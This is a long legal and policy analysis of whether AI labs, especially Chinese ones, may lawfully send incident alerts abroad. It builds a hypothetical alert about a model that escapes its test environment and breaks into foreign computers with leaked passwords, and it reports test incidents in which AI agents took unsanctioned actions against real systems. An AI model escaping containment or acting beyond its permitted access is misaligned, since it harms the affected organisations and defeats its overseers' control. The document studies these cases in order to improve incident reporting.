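# Laws that restrict or compel AI firms' disclosures abroad, and whether firms in rival states could report to a shared alert channel

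## What an AI alert contains and which laws govern sending it abroad

An AI alert is a message sent promptly to warn others that an AI system has caused, or may soon cause, serious harm, so that they can act. The company that built the system will often send the alert, since it usually holds the logs. The people who need the alert may be in a dozen countries. An alert channel, where one exists, is the standing arrangement for sending such messages.

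Sending an alert across a border can be a legal problem as well as a technical one. A company's home state, meaning the state where it has its headquarters and main legal exposure, may restrict what information leaves the country and may also have the power to demand that information for its own agencies. Chinese, American and European law all contain relevant rules, but legislators wrote most of them to deal with weapons technology, foreign lawsuits, espionage or personal data. Few people have written about how these rules apply to an AI alert, so much of the analysis has to start from the texts of the laws.

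Suppose engineers at an AI lab discover that a model under test has escaped its test environment and broken into computers in several countries. They are not sure it has stopped. They want to warn everyone at once, and their lawyers want to know what the lab may send and to whom.

Milder versions of this have already happened. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics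 Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. But nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Whatever the reason for the delay, three months is far too long for a warning that others are supposed to act on.

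### A specimen alert

Suppose the lab drafts a message with seven fields, which separate kinds of information that a law might treat differently. The fields are meant for legal analysis and don't follow any official form.

| Field | What it covers | What the lab writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident | That something happened, when, and how severe it is | Serious incident, began 02:10 UTC on 3 March, possibly continuing. Unauthorised access to live systems in three countries. No known injuries. |
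| 2. Source | The model and its developer | An unreleased model, with its internal name and version, and the name of the lab. |
| 3. Behaviour | What the model did | It left its test environment, searched the internet for remote-login services and entered those it could open. |
| 4. Victims and logs | Who was affected, with the records | A hospital group in Brazil, a port operator in Singapore, a university in Germany. Access logs with network addresses and account names. |
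| 5. Trigger | The weakness or method that set it off, in general terms | The test environment had an unintended route to the internet, and the model reused leaked passwords. |
| 6. Internal causes | Why the developer's own system failed | Details of the training method, the containment software and its source code, and extracts from the model's reasoning. |
| 7. Protective steps | What recipients should do now | Close remote login from outside, change passwords, block the listed addresses, search for the listed signs of entry. |

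These fields differ a good deal in how much they reveal. The bare fact of the incident (field 1) fits in three sentences and contains no technical details. The hospital's network staff need the protective steps (field 7) first, and can follow them without knowing anything about AI.

The logs (field 4) contain account names, which European law may treat as personal data, and they show how to get into a port's computers. If the port and the developer were Chinese, the logs might well count as "important data", the Chinese legal category for data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public interests. Exporting such data requires a security assessment. American export controls might also cover the internal causes (field 6). Even without source code, a detailed account of how the lab trained and contained the model might be "technology", which those controls define as information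 needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether written, spoken or shown.

The trigger (field 5) poses a different problem. Defenders need to know roughly how the model got in, but an attacker can learn what to try from the same sentence. The specimen therefore keeps to general terms and omits anything like working instructions. Even the model's name (field 2) is sensitive, since it can reveal to competitors and foreign agencies that an unreleased system exists and something of what it can do.

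A lab can send the seven fields at different times and to different people. It could send the protective steps to everyone within the hour, give the hospital only its own logs, and keep the internal causes for a later technical report. Much of the legal argument depends on how far a lab can split the message before it stops being useful.

Severity is hard to fill in because legal systems do not share a scale. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and colleagues of California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI models, with the EU AI Act. The two laws use different categories of harm, and the Californian "critical safety incident" has no direct counterpart in the EU regime. Gomez and colleagues also found no mechanism for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and no duty to report near misses. Three intrusions in three countries, each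 fairly minor where it occurred, might therefore never add up to a reportable event anywhere.

### What a law can do to the message

A law can affect an alert in four ways. It can forbid a firm from sending the alert, require an authority's approval before the information leaves the country, require the firm to give the state a copy, or require the firm to keep quiet, usually about the state's own involvement.

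A ban and an approval rule both stop an engineer from sending an alert immediately, but under an approval rule an official can allow it. The delay then depends on how quickly the lab can find that official and get an answer. For the urgent parts of an alert, slow approval has the same effect as a ban. If a model entered a hospital's systems last night, for example, approval three weeks later would be too late to help the hospital.

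Compelled access is a state's legal power to make a firm or person hand over information or assist its agencies. It need not delay an alert, but it can give the state the alert's contents. If the lab must give its government the logs and the description of the weakness, an intelligence service could learn how to break into foreign computers while they are still vulnerable. The state can also use this power on the alert channel if the channel has staff or servers in that state.

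The law typically silences a lab through a secrecy order, which forbids the recipient to reveal a government demand or what it concerns. A lab under such an order could send an accurate alert and still be unable to tell the channel that an agency has a copy. If the order covered the incident itself, the lab might be unable to send anything, and no one abroad could tell from its silence that an incident had occurred.

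These effects can apply to different fields of one message, and several can apply at once. A lab might be free to send the protective steps, need a licence to share the internal causes, and be required to give its government the logs without disclosing that requirement. It may also not know which of these rules applies. That uncertainty is not itself a legal effect, but it can lead a cautious legal department to block the message, just as a ban would.

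### Why the recipient matters

Whether an alert is lawful to send can depend on who receives it. China's Data Security Law, for instance, requires approval before anyone hands data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body. US export controls, the subject of a June 2026 government letter, depend more on what the information is and which country or foreign national receives it. Blocking statutes forbid people or firms to comply with certain foreign laws or requests, or to give foreign authorities certain information. They often presuppose a request from abroad, whereas a lab sends an alert without being asked.

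Such laws apply most clearly to disclosures to a foreign court, because whatever reaches it may become evidence. A foreign regulator is harder to classify. It may be the body best able to warn local hospitals, but it may also have the power to fine the lab, in which case the alert could be used as an admission. A Chinese lawyer would want guidance before an incident on whether such a regulator counts as "law enforcement".

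If a statute names only courts and national regulators, it is unclear how it applies to an international body. The body's membership then matters, because if every member state can read what it receives, sending it the logs is close to sending them to each of those governments. Here, a channel is "neutral" only if no single state or bloc controls it, but a neutral channel may still be unable to keep information confidential.

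A lab that publishes an alert doesn't have to choose who receives it. The port, the university and the hospital can all read it at the same time, and some export rules treat published information more leniently than a private transfer. But anyone who wants to repeat the attack can read it too. A lab could reasonably publish the protective steps, though publishing the logs would be reckless.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

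The most prominent arrangement between rival states so far connects two governments. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, 2026). Bessent had spent the weekend in talks with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, ahead of President Xi Jinping's state visit. China's commerce ministry later called these exchanges the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed them under existing trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The idea therefore came up through trade diplomacy, and Bessent has been its main public advocate.

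The United States and China reached an agreement within the week. The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both. The American version sets up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version uses "AI incidents". Both also create a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The difference in names may be harmless, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for AI generally. But elsewhere the term usually means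 AI far beyond human ability, and a channel limited to such AI would not carry the specimen alert.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in a speech on 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. EconoTimes adds that either government could swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither passage mentions companies. On that description, a lab informs its own government, which then decides whether to tell the other side, so the design includes something very like prior approval, whatever export law may provide. Neither the Brazilian hospital nor the German university appears in the design.

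In September, Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes found that by 17 November public documents still did not say who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. For example, if an American lab's model had entered a Chinese power company, an honest description of its behaviour (field 3) would read much like an account of state hacking. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested beginning with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. For the specimen, that would probably mean sharing the incident, the behaviour and the protective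 steps, without the logs or internal causes.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi urged more communication and coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. It mentions neither the incident channel nor the dialogue session due that month, so it is unclear from this account whether the session took place. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction at the time of the meeting over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

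### Wider arrangements

A channel for two governments is narrower than one that any developer could use. In September, OpenAI made a broader request, calling on governments and critical infrastructure operators worldwide to set up "secure channels of communication" about threats and emerging vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts told ABC News that substantial cooperation between China and the United States was unlikely anytime soon because both treat AI as an area of economic and military competition.

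The two governments also disagree about where wider cooperation should take place. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, alongside talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Backers of an alert channel would have to persuade Washington that, because it is voluntary, it does not impose such rules.

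Several multilateral bodies already work on AI. All UN members met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and on 16 July twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the organization as an infrastructure and capacity-building project for developing countries, with no major Western democracy among its founders. Its announced programme consists of training places and regional cooperation centres. Government AI safety institutes have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose name suggests a focus on testing. These facts don't establish whether any of these bodies would accept an alert sent directly by a company, or what it would do with one.

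Graylin reports that participants in a session at the Shanghai conference proposed a common incident taxonomy, a reporting schema and thresholds for identifying urgent cases. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded while expecting to remain adversaries. He also warns that Chinese regulators concentrate on information security and content control, so proposals framed around AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far, while those framed around cyber, biological or chemical misuse may do better. The specimen falls between these two categories. Nobody misused the model, but the hospital experienced an ordinary computer intrusion, and a sender could describe it that way.

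National authorities are a patchy alternative. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were binding law. Duties to report serious incidents mostly use channels set up under older regimes, and they fall more on those who deploy or supply AI applications than on those who build the models. A lab alerting three governments might therefore have to write to a cybersecurity agency in one and a data-protection authority in another, and find no obvious office in the third.

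### Where opinions divide

Views differ on whether developers from rival states could all report to one neutral channel. A Chinese developer arguably may not do so on its own initiative, because Chinese law requires it to go through an official to reach any foreign recipient. Export controls arguably leave American developers in much the same position. A more pessimistic view is that no recipient can be neutral in any useful sense while states can secretly compel firms and their staff to hand over information. However, one reading of the blocking statutes is that they restrict answers to foreign demands but not volunteered warnings. The most optimistic view is that a short warning that omits logs and internal causes is already lawful in both China and the United States.

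Reading the statutes more closely can narrow these disagreements but probably cannot end them, because they also depend on how firms and governments behave. The first question is whether firms report at all when the law is unclear, and the handling of software flaws offers some evidence. The second is whether governments that can refuse permission grant it, a decision they have faced with company audits, technical standards and disease outbreaks. The third is whether an outside recipient can protect what it receives, including from the states that fund it and sit on its board.

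## The case that Chinese law bars direct reporting

Suppose the lab in the specimen is in Beijing and keeps its logs on a server there. A hospital group in Brazil and a university in Germany need its warning, and a German regulator will also want one. The argument that the lab must first get permission from the Chinese state begins with one sentence of the Data Security Law, China's general data statute, in force since September 2021. Export rules cover much of what that sentence does not cover.

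### Article 36 of the Data Security Law

The second sentence of Article 36 of the *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Stanford University's DigiChina, 2021) forbids organisations and individuals in China to give "data stored within the mainland territory" to foreign judicial or law-enforcement institutions without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. Article 3 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. Cory (2026) notes in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the ban applies however sensitive or trivial the data is. If an engineer in Beijing saves a note that an incident began at 02:10, the note is data stored in China, just as source code is. Article 36 has no exception for emergencies.

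The law also does not define a foreign law-enforcement institution. In *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), practitioners at the Chinese firm Global Law Office, think the term, read literally, could cover every American state and federal court and any part of the executive branch, including the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A German data-protection authority can impose fines, so it would clearly qualify. The UK AI Security Institute is a harder case because it tests models and does not impose penalties, but it is part of the executive. The European Commission does not belong to any one country, though Chinese officials may not give that much weight. *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*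 (Mei, 2026) reports that in May 2026 China's Ministry of Justice used a separate counter-jurisdiction regulation against an EU investigation.

A lab sends an alert without being asked, so it matters whether Article 36 covers data that a firm volunteers. Both earlier drafts of the law dealt with data that foreign agencies had requested, but the final text dropped that condition. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a firm needs approval even when it contacts a foreign agency on its own initiative, such as to disclose information voluntarily in a foreign bribery case or to make ordinary financial filings with the SEC.

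One Chinese lawyer describes the rule more narrowly. Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, lists Article 36 under blocking statutes and refers to companies providing data "as requested". The article's first sentence gives this description some support because it explains how Chinese authorities handle foreign requests. But the ban is in a separate sentence that doesn't mention requests, and it is hard to see why legislators would have removed the words about requests if they wanted to keep that limit. Zhou and colleagues' broader reading is probably the better one, and a lab's lawyers would be rash to rely on the narrower one during an incident.

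Article 48 sets two tiers of penalties. For an ordinary breach, the firm can be fined 100,000 to 1 million yuan and each responsible person 10,000 to 100,000. If the breach has "serious consequences", the firm's fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan (about $735,000), individuals face fines of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the authorities may suspend the firm's business or revoke its licence. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but it could not operate without a licence. The personal fines may do more to deter a firm from reporting. Zhou and colleagues think they could fall on an IT manager, a data protection officer, the head of legal or whichever senior person makes the final decision, which would include an executive who approves an alert.

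Legislators raised these penalties during drafting. The first draft had none for this offence, and the second capped fines for firms at 1 million yuan. Zhou and colleagues took the increases as a sign that the government meant to enforce the rule. Enforcement has tightened in a related area. Cory reports that in September 2025 regulators penalised the fashion house Dior for sending personal information to its French parent company without approval.

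Article 36 applies only to data stored in mainland China. Zhou and colleagues think it generally doesn't cover data that originates in China but goes straight to a server abroad. If the lab had run its test on rented machines in Singapore, the original logs might fall outside the article, and a foreign subsidiary could then send them. If the logs were in China, the parent's liability would depend on how much it controlled, knew about and agreed to the transfer. The parent would probably know about an escape that engineers in Beijing had investigated. Chinese rules also require firms to store some kinds of data at home, so a lab couldn't simply move all its servers abroad in advance.

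### Whether an international safety body counts

On the wording alone, a shared alert channel is probably not a foreign judicial or law-enforcement institution. An organisation set up by treaty, or by the AI industry, is not an institution of a foreign country. If it only receives warnings and passes them on, without investigating or punishing anyone, it is not a judicial or law-enforcement institution either. This is the weakest point in the case for a complete bar, and anyone designing an alert channel would want to rely on it.

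The difficulty is that a foreign agency may later receive the alert. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to watch for any sign that a foreign agency may become involved. If there is one, they say, the company needs Chinese approval before the data goes to that agency, even if the data has already left China lawfully. They had in mind a multinational's headquarters passing files from its Chinese branch to American prosecutors. A channel whose members include national regulators looks rather similar, and Chinese officials could say that the lab had used it as an intermediary.

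Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) raised the possibility that Article 36 covers transfers to private parties abroad who are collecting evidence for civil disputes, as well as to foreign governments. The firm expected the government to issue more detailed guidance. Jones Day also noted that the law does not specify what counts as a transfer to a foreign authority or how to obtain approval, a point Cory still relied on in 2026. Zhou and colleagues noted that it is also unclear which authority gives approval. A lab that wanted to ask whether Article 36 covers a particular safety body would therefore have to work out whom to ask.

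A body would have a good argument that Article 36 does not apply to it if it had no enforcement powers and its rules forbade it to pass identifiable data to any agency that did. But that argument rests only on the article's wording, and Chinese officials might not accept it from a body funded largely by the United States.

### Rules on exporting data and technology

Even if Article 36 does not cover the safety body, the lab is still sending data out of China, and the export rules apply whether the recipient is a regulator, a hospital or a university. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and data regulator, answered journalists' questions about the rules in 2022. Its *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* explains that "export" includes letting anyone abroad open data that stays on a server in China. Under that definition, a channel with its servers in Shanghai, where the World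 AI Cooperation Organization has its seat, would still fall under the rules if members overseas could read the files.

The chief restriction is the Cyberspace Administration's security assessment for important data, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It is hard to know which data counts as important. Under Article 21 of the Data Security Law, government departments and regions draw up their own catalogues. Yin and colleagues write that, under a 2024 provision, a firm need not declare data as important for this purpose unless officials have notified it or published rules designate the data. But the same provision also tells firms to identify and declare important data themselves, and Cory cites an analysis by Sacks, Chen Zeng and Webster that found no official guidance reconciling the two instructions. Cory argues that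 regulators can use the vagueness to designate commercial data as important after the fact.

The closest thing to a concrete answer for an AI lab is the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, the city's list of data that firms in its free-trade zone cannot export without clearance. Its AI chapter classifies high-value sensitive material produced by research and development as important data, such as algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data. This category fits the internal causes in the specimen (field 6) quite well, and perhaps some of the logs. But a note limits the chapter to exports of training data in text, speech and images. Records of what a model did during an evaluation are not training data in the usual sense, so on a strict reading the chapter may not apply to them.

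Other chapters of the list cover data closer to what an alert would contain. For self-driving cars, important data includes "security incidents", threat intelligence and hidden safety risks affecting vehicles and the platforms that connect them. A company whose driving model had begun to misbehave would therefore need clearance for the incident report itself. The logistics chapter names the operating and security data of seaports, so if the port in the specimen were Chinese, its access logs would very likely qualify. Cory reports that since April 2025 a list from one free-trade zone has applied automatically in the others. Firms in the zones may freely export data that the lists leave out. The Beijing chapters on AI and medicine, for example, do not list advice that hospitals close remote login.

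Personal information is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Yin and colleagues explain that a firm outside critical infrastructure can send abroad the non-sensitive details of fewer than 100,000 people in a year without any of the usual procedures, and the account names in three organisations' logs would normally fall well below that. The 2024 rules also exempt transfers needed to protect someone's life in an emergency, the only emergency exception in these rules that clearly covers a situation like an alert. Cory points out that this exemption disappears if officials have classed the information as important data, and that nobody has said who decides whether a transfer is "necessary". The exemption also does not obviously override the Personal Information Protection Law's counterpart to Article 36 of the Data Security Law, which forbids giving personal information stored in China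 to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval. Serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a firm up to 5 percent of its previous year's revenue, which for a big company is far more than the Data Security Law's 5 million yuan.

China also controls exports of technology. Article 25 of the Data Security Law applies export controls to data in controlled categories, and the Beijing list leaves technical material on controlled items to the export-control and foreign-trade laws, so the free-trade zone's looser rules do not apply to it. For most AI labs, the main document is the catalogue of technologies that firms may not export, or may export only with a licence. It has no entry for large language models, generative AI or AI agents, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). The closest item, added in 2020, covers technology for personalised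 recommendations. A detailed account of why a recommendation system failed might therefore need a licence, but an account of why a language model escaped its test environment probably wouldn't, unless it touched some other controlled item.

State secrets law is harder to assess from outside, because officials decide what is secret. China's 2024 revision of its State Secrets Law added a duty to protect "work secrets", meaning information that state bodies produce or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but would do some harm if leaked. A private lab's own logs don't fit that description, but the lab may also hold information from the state if its model is running inside a ministry or if it has received an official assessment of the incident. For example, if the lab reports the escape to a regulator, the regulator might reply with its view of the cause and of which Chinese networks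 are vulnerable. Including that reply in the alert would be much riskier than sending only the lab's own findings, and by the second day the engineers might find it hard to separate the two.

### What changed in 2026

In April, the Chinese government showed how far it would go to keep AI technology under its control. Its National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to unwind Meta's roughly $2 billion deal to buy Manus, a start-up of Chinese origin that makes AI agents. Before agreeing to the sale, Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure there and in the Cayman Islands. The commission looked beyond the offshore companies and considered where engineers had developed the technology and built up their expertise, and how the intellectual property had left China. Morgan Lewis describes the order as the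 first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign-investment security review to undo a cross-border AI transaction.

The Manus order concerned a change of ownership, so it is no precedent for treating a warning as an export. After the order, however, a lab that moved its incident team to Singapore to report freely could not assume that Beijing would regard the team as foreign. Morgan Lewis argues that regulators used the investment review partly because the export catalogue does not cover AI agents, whereas the review applies a broad test of "important information technology" that may affect national security. On that account, the gap in the catalogue did not prevent regulators from acting under another power.

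New published rules followed. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved its Regulations on Outbound Investment on 17 April, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026), and they took effect on 1 July. Drafting took more than a year, according to an official explanation cited in Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* (2026), so the rules were not simply a reaction to Manus.

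Article 13 of the *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment* matters most here. In Xinhua's English text, it forbids investors to export banned technology or data, or to export restricted technology or data without permission. It also forbids them to do so indirectly by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across the border or arranging training. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that some Chinese investors had thought such methods fell into a grey area because no rule expressly prohibited them.

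Article 13 would seldom apply to a warning sent abroad, even though a video call in which engineers in Beijing explained a containment failure to foreign analysts would be "technical guidance" in the everyday sense. The article covers investors "when conducting outbound investment activities", which the regulations define as acquiring ownership, control or similar rights in foreign businesses or assets. A lab does not acquire any such rights by sending a warning. The technology must also be banned or restricted, so the gap in the catalogue matters here too. Article 14 leaves cross-border data flows to existing laws, and Article 22 largely does the same for evidence in foreign investigations connected with an investment. A lab with an overseas subsidiary has more reason to worry, since explaining the failure to the subsidiary's staff might look like part of running the investment.

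Accounts of the rules differ in emphasis. The Financial Express' *China tightens overseas investment rules after blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a ban on moving talent abroad in sensitive sectors without approval. That is broader than Article 13, which prohibits transferring controlled technology through people. The article also quotes Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thinks the rules consolidate earlier ministry rules and aim mainly to stop Chinese firms from selling strategic assets to foreigners. *China Unveils New Outbound Investment Rules To Strengthen Cross-Border Safeguards* (2026), from the state broadcaster CGTN, presents the rules as clearer guardrails for companies going abroad rather than a barrier to doing so.

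The evidence for limits on researchers' travel comes from press reports rather than published rules. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving* relays a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that people working on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission to leave the country. According to an earlier report, from March 2025, the authorities were only advising AI executives against trips to the United States. Without a published rule, outsiders cannot check whom the requirement covers or how long permission takes. If the story is right, a lab could not count on sending its best engineer to a channel's headquarters to explain what happened, though it could still send an email, subject to the restrictions described above.

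### The state hears first

While the lab works out what it may send abroad, other rules require it to inform the Chinese authorities. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents to the relevant authorities, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which includes the October 2025 amendments. Providers of network products must also report flaws and other risks they discover. Measures in force since 1 November 2025 set the deadlines for incidents that officials class as "relatively severe" or worse. Yin and colleagues list these deadlines, along with stricter ones for finance.

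| Who reports | First report | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | Within one hour, to the sector's regulator and the police | Further findings within 72 hours of the first report; summary within 30 days of finishing the response |
| Other network operators | Within four hours, to the local cyberspace administration | The same |
| Financial institutions under the central bank | Brief report within one hour, detailed report within 24 hours | For severe incidents, an update every two hours; final report within ten working days of finishing the response |
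| Securities and futures firms | Promptly, whatever the severity | For potentially severe incidents, an update every 30 minutes until systems are back to normal |

An AI lab would usually be in the second row, unless the authorities had designated its systems as critical infrastructure. If it discovered the escape at 03:00, it would have to report to the cyberspace administration by 07:00. That report covers the affected systems, the harm so far and the steps taken. Within the next 72 hours, the lab can add leads for tracing the incident and an analysis of its root cause. This information roughly matches fields 1, 3, 4 and 6 of the specimen. The state would therefore receive the most sensitive parts of the alert early, and it also has separate powers under the National Intelligence Law.

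The four-hour duty might not apply. An incident counts as "relatively severe" mainly because of its scale: a breach affecting one million people, a total outage of at least ten minutes in critical infrastructure, or any breach of important data. These thresholds seem to concern damage to the operator's own systems and data, so a model that escaped from a Beijing lab and did all its harm abroad might not meet any of them. Most labs would probably report it anyway, since the statute's general duty to report incidents is loosely worded and they would not want to have to justify their silence later.

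None of these reporting rules, as Yin and colleagues describe them, requires a firm to wait for a reply before it warns others. The Cybersecurity Law requires providers to inform their users about security flaws, and the Data Security Law imposes a similar duty after a data incident. A lab whose model served customers abroad could therefore argue that it was obliged to tell them. That argument would not cover the hospital in the specimen, which was not a customer.

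A firm that publishes the warning is also subject to state rules. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law requires anyone who publicly releases information about vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks or intrusions to follow national rules, which include a separate regime for software flaws. The list of addresses to block and signs of entry to look for (field 7) is this kind of information. Under Article 23 of the Data Security Law, the authorities issue public warnings after a data incident. Together, these provisions suggest a system in which firms report to the state, which then warns everyone else.

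Yin and colleagues list a telephone hotline, a website, an email address, a fax number and two WeChat services through which a firm can report an incident to the Cyberspace Administration, but the Data Security Law provides no comparable channels for a firm that needs permission under Article 36. An official who answers the hotline at night will take the report, but may have no power to let the lab send it abroad.

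### Beijing's reasons

Chinese officials and scholars defend these rules mainly as a response to foreign governments seeking data held in China. Pekingnology's *On cross-border data access* (2022) translates an article setting out this position by Zhang Peng, a researcher at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing. Zhang writes that a state that obtains data stored in another without consent is in effect enforcing its own law on foreign soil. Enough data, or data of the right kind, could also be useful to foreign intelligence agencies. The main target is the American CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data directly from companies, wherever they store it. China's 2020 Global Data Security Initiative accordingly asks states to use judicial assistance or other agreements instead of going through companies or individuals.

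Zhang gives an example from 2017, when American prosecutors investigating a Hong Kong company for suspected breaches of sanctions on North Korea subpoenaed the US branches of three Chinese banks for transaction records. The banks replied that Chinese rules forbade them to hand over the records, and asked the court to defer to Chinese law. American courts have mostly rejected such pleas, partly because they believe that Chinese firms that comply with a US order will not be severely punished at home. That reasoning may help to explain why the fines under the Data Security Law rose so steeply between drafts, because a firm can resist a foreign court more convincingly if it could lose its licence for obeying.

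Reciprocity is the other part of the defence. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the principle of "equality and reciprocity", and Article 26 allows China to respond in kind to discriminatory restrictions on its data and technology. Hong (2021), comparing American, European and Chinese practice in *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据*, observes that every government wants to obtain evidence from abroad while guarding its own. Hong thinks China's approach largely kept a pre-internet idea of sovereignty that ties data to physical borders. Xu (2021), in *自由与安全*, argues from the same principle of reciprocity for more openness, saying that because China would want important data from abroad, it should give other countries a regular channel for obtaining data from China.

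This argument is a serious defence against subpoenas, and other governments have similar worries about the CLOUD Act, but it applies poorly to an alert. A lab that warns a Brazilian hospital does so voluntarily, and Brazil is not enforcing its law in Beijing by reading the message. The ban probably covers volunteered data because companies under foreign investigation often "volunteer" evidence in the hope of lenient treatment, so a ban limited to formal requests would have been easy to avoid. Legislators who had that practice in mind may never have considered a warning about a runaway computer system.

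Beijing's position also allows for fast communication between governments, but it is much harder to reconcile with a company reporting directly to a foreign body. Zhang reports that in 2021 China proposed to a UN expert group on cybercrime that states set up a quick-response mechanism for judicial and police cooperation, with documents exchanged online.

### Discretion, and a firm with hours to act

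Most of these rules require approval for disclosure rather than prohibit it, which weakens the case for a bar. Their categories are also so loosely defined that an official who wanted a warning to go out could find that it contained no important data or that the recipient was not a law-enforcement body, or could simply approve it. Ding (2024), in *The Making of Data Security Law in China*, describes the Data Security Law as a basic law with many clauses of general principle, which depends on other rules for specific guidance. Cory, who is far more critical, stresses how much discretion this gives the state. If the government decided that AI alerts served China's interests, it could allow them immediately without amending any statute.

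There is some evidence that officials use their discretion to permit data transfers. Zhou and colleagues mention that companies have applied, formally and informally, to send evidence abroad under an older law on criminal assistance, but do not report how many succeeded. Yin and colleagues describe the Cyberspace Administration's usual enforcement style as "soft", with informal inquiries and private talks more common than penalties. The 2024 rules considerably relaxed restrictions on data exports. In 2025 regulators gave financial institutions guidelines listing routine transfers that need no procedure and others that regulators will generally accept as necessary. Under Beijing's data list, companies testing self-driving cars in the city's demonstration zone can skip the security assessment if their data meets official requirements and they have filed the right papers.

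In all these examples, officials permitted a type of transfer in advance, for reasons of trade. None shows an official approving an unexpected, embarrassing disclosure overnight. The only firm figure for the length of a Chinese security review comes from the investment regime, where Morgan Lewis calculates a maximum of about 150 working days. A data request should be far quicker than a takeover review, but the specimen alert loses most of its value within a day.

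An official who has discretion to approve an alert also takes a personal risk in using it. Article 50 of the Data Security Law provides for sanctions against state personnel who neglect their duties or abuse their authority. Approving an alert that turns out to expose a weakness in a Chinese port would be a visible mistake, so asking for more information is safer in the short term. Vague rules would let a confident minister approve the message, but they give a junior official good reason to refer it to a superior.

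A Chinese lab would therefore do better to seek approval before anything goes wrong. It could ask the Cyberspace Administration to clear a standard form for a named list of recipients, containing only the bare facts of the incident, a general description of the behaviour and the protective steps. To prepare, it could follow Zhou and colleagues' advice to companies that expect to apply under Article 36, which is to filter out sensitive data, keep the volume small enough to justify, and assess the possible harm to national security and the public interest. The published rules don't guarantee that the regulator would agree to such a form, or even reply. But a lab without one risks fines and its licence if it sends an alert at 03:00, while nothing in these laws punishes it for failing to warn a hospital in Brazil.

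## The case that US export controls bar it too

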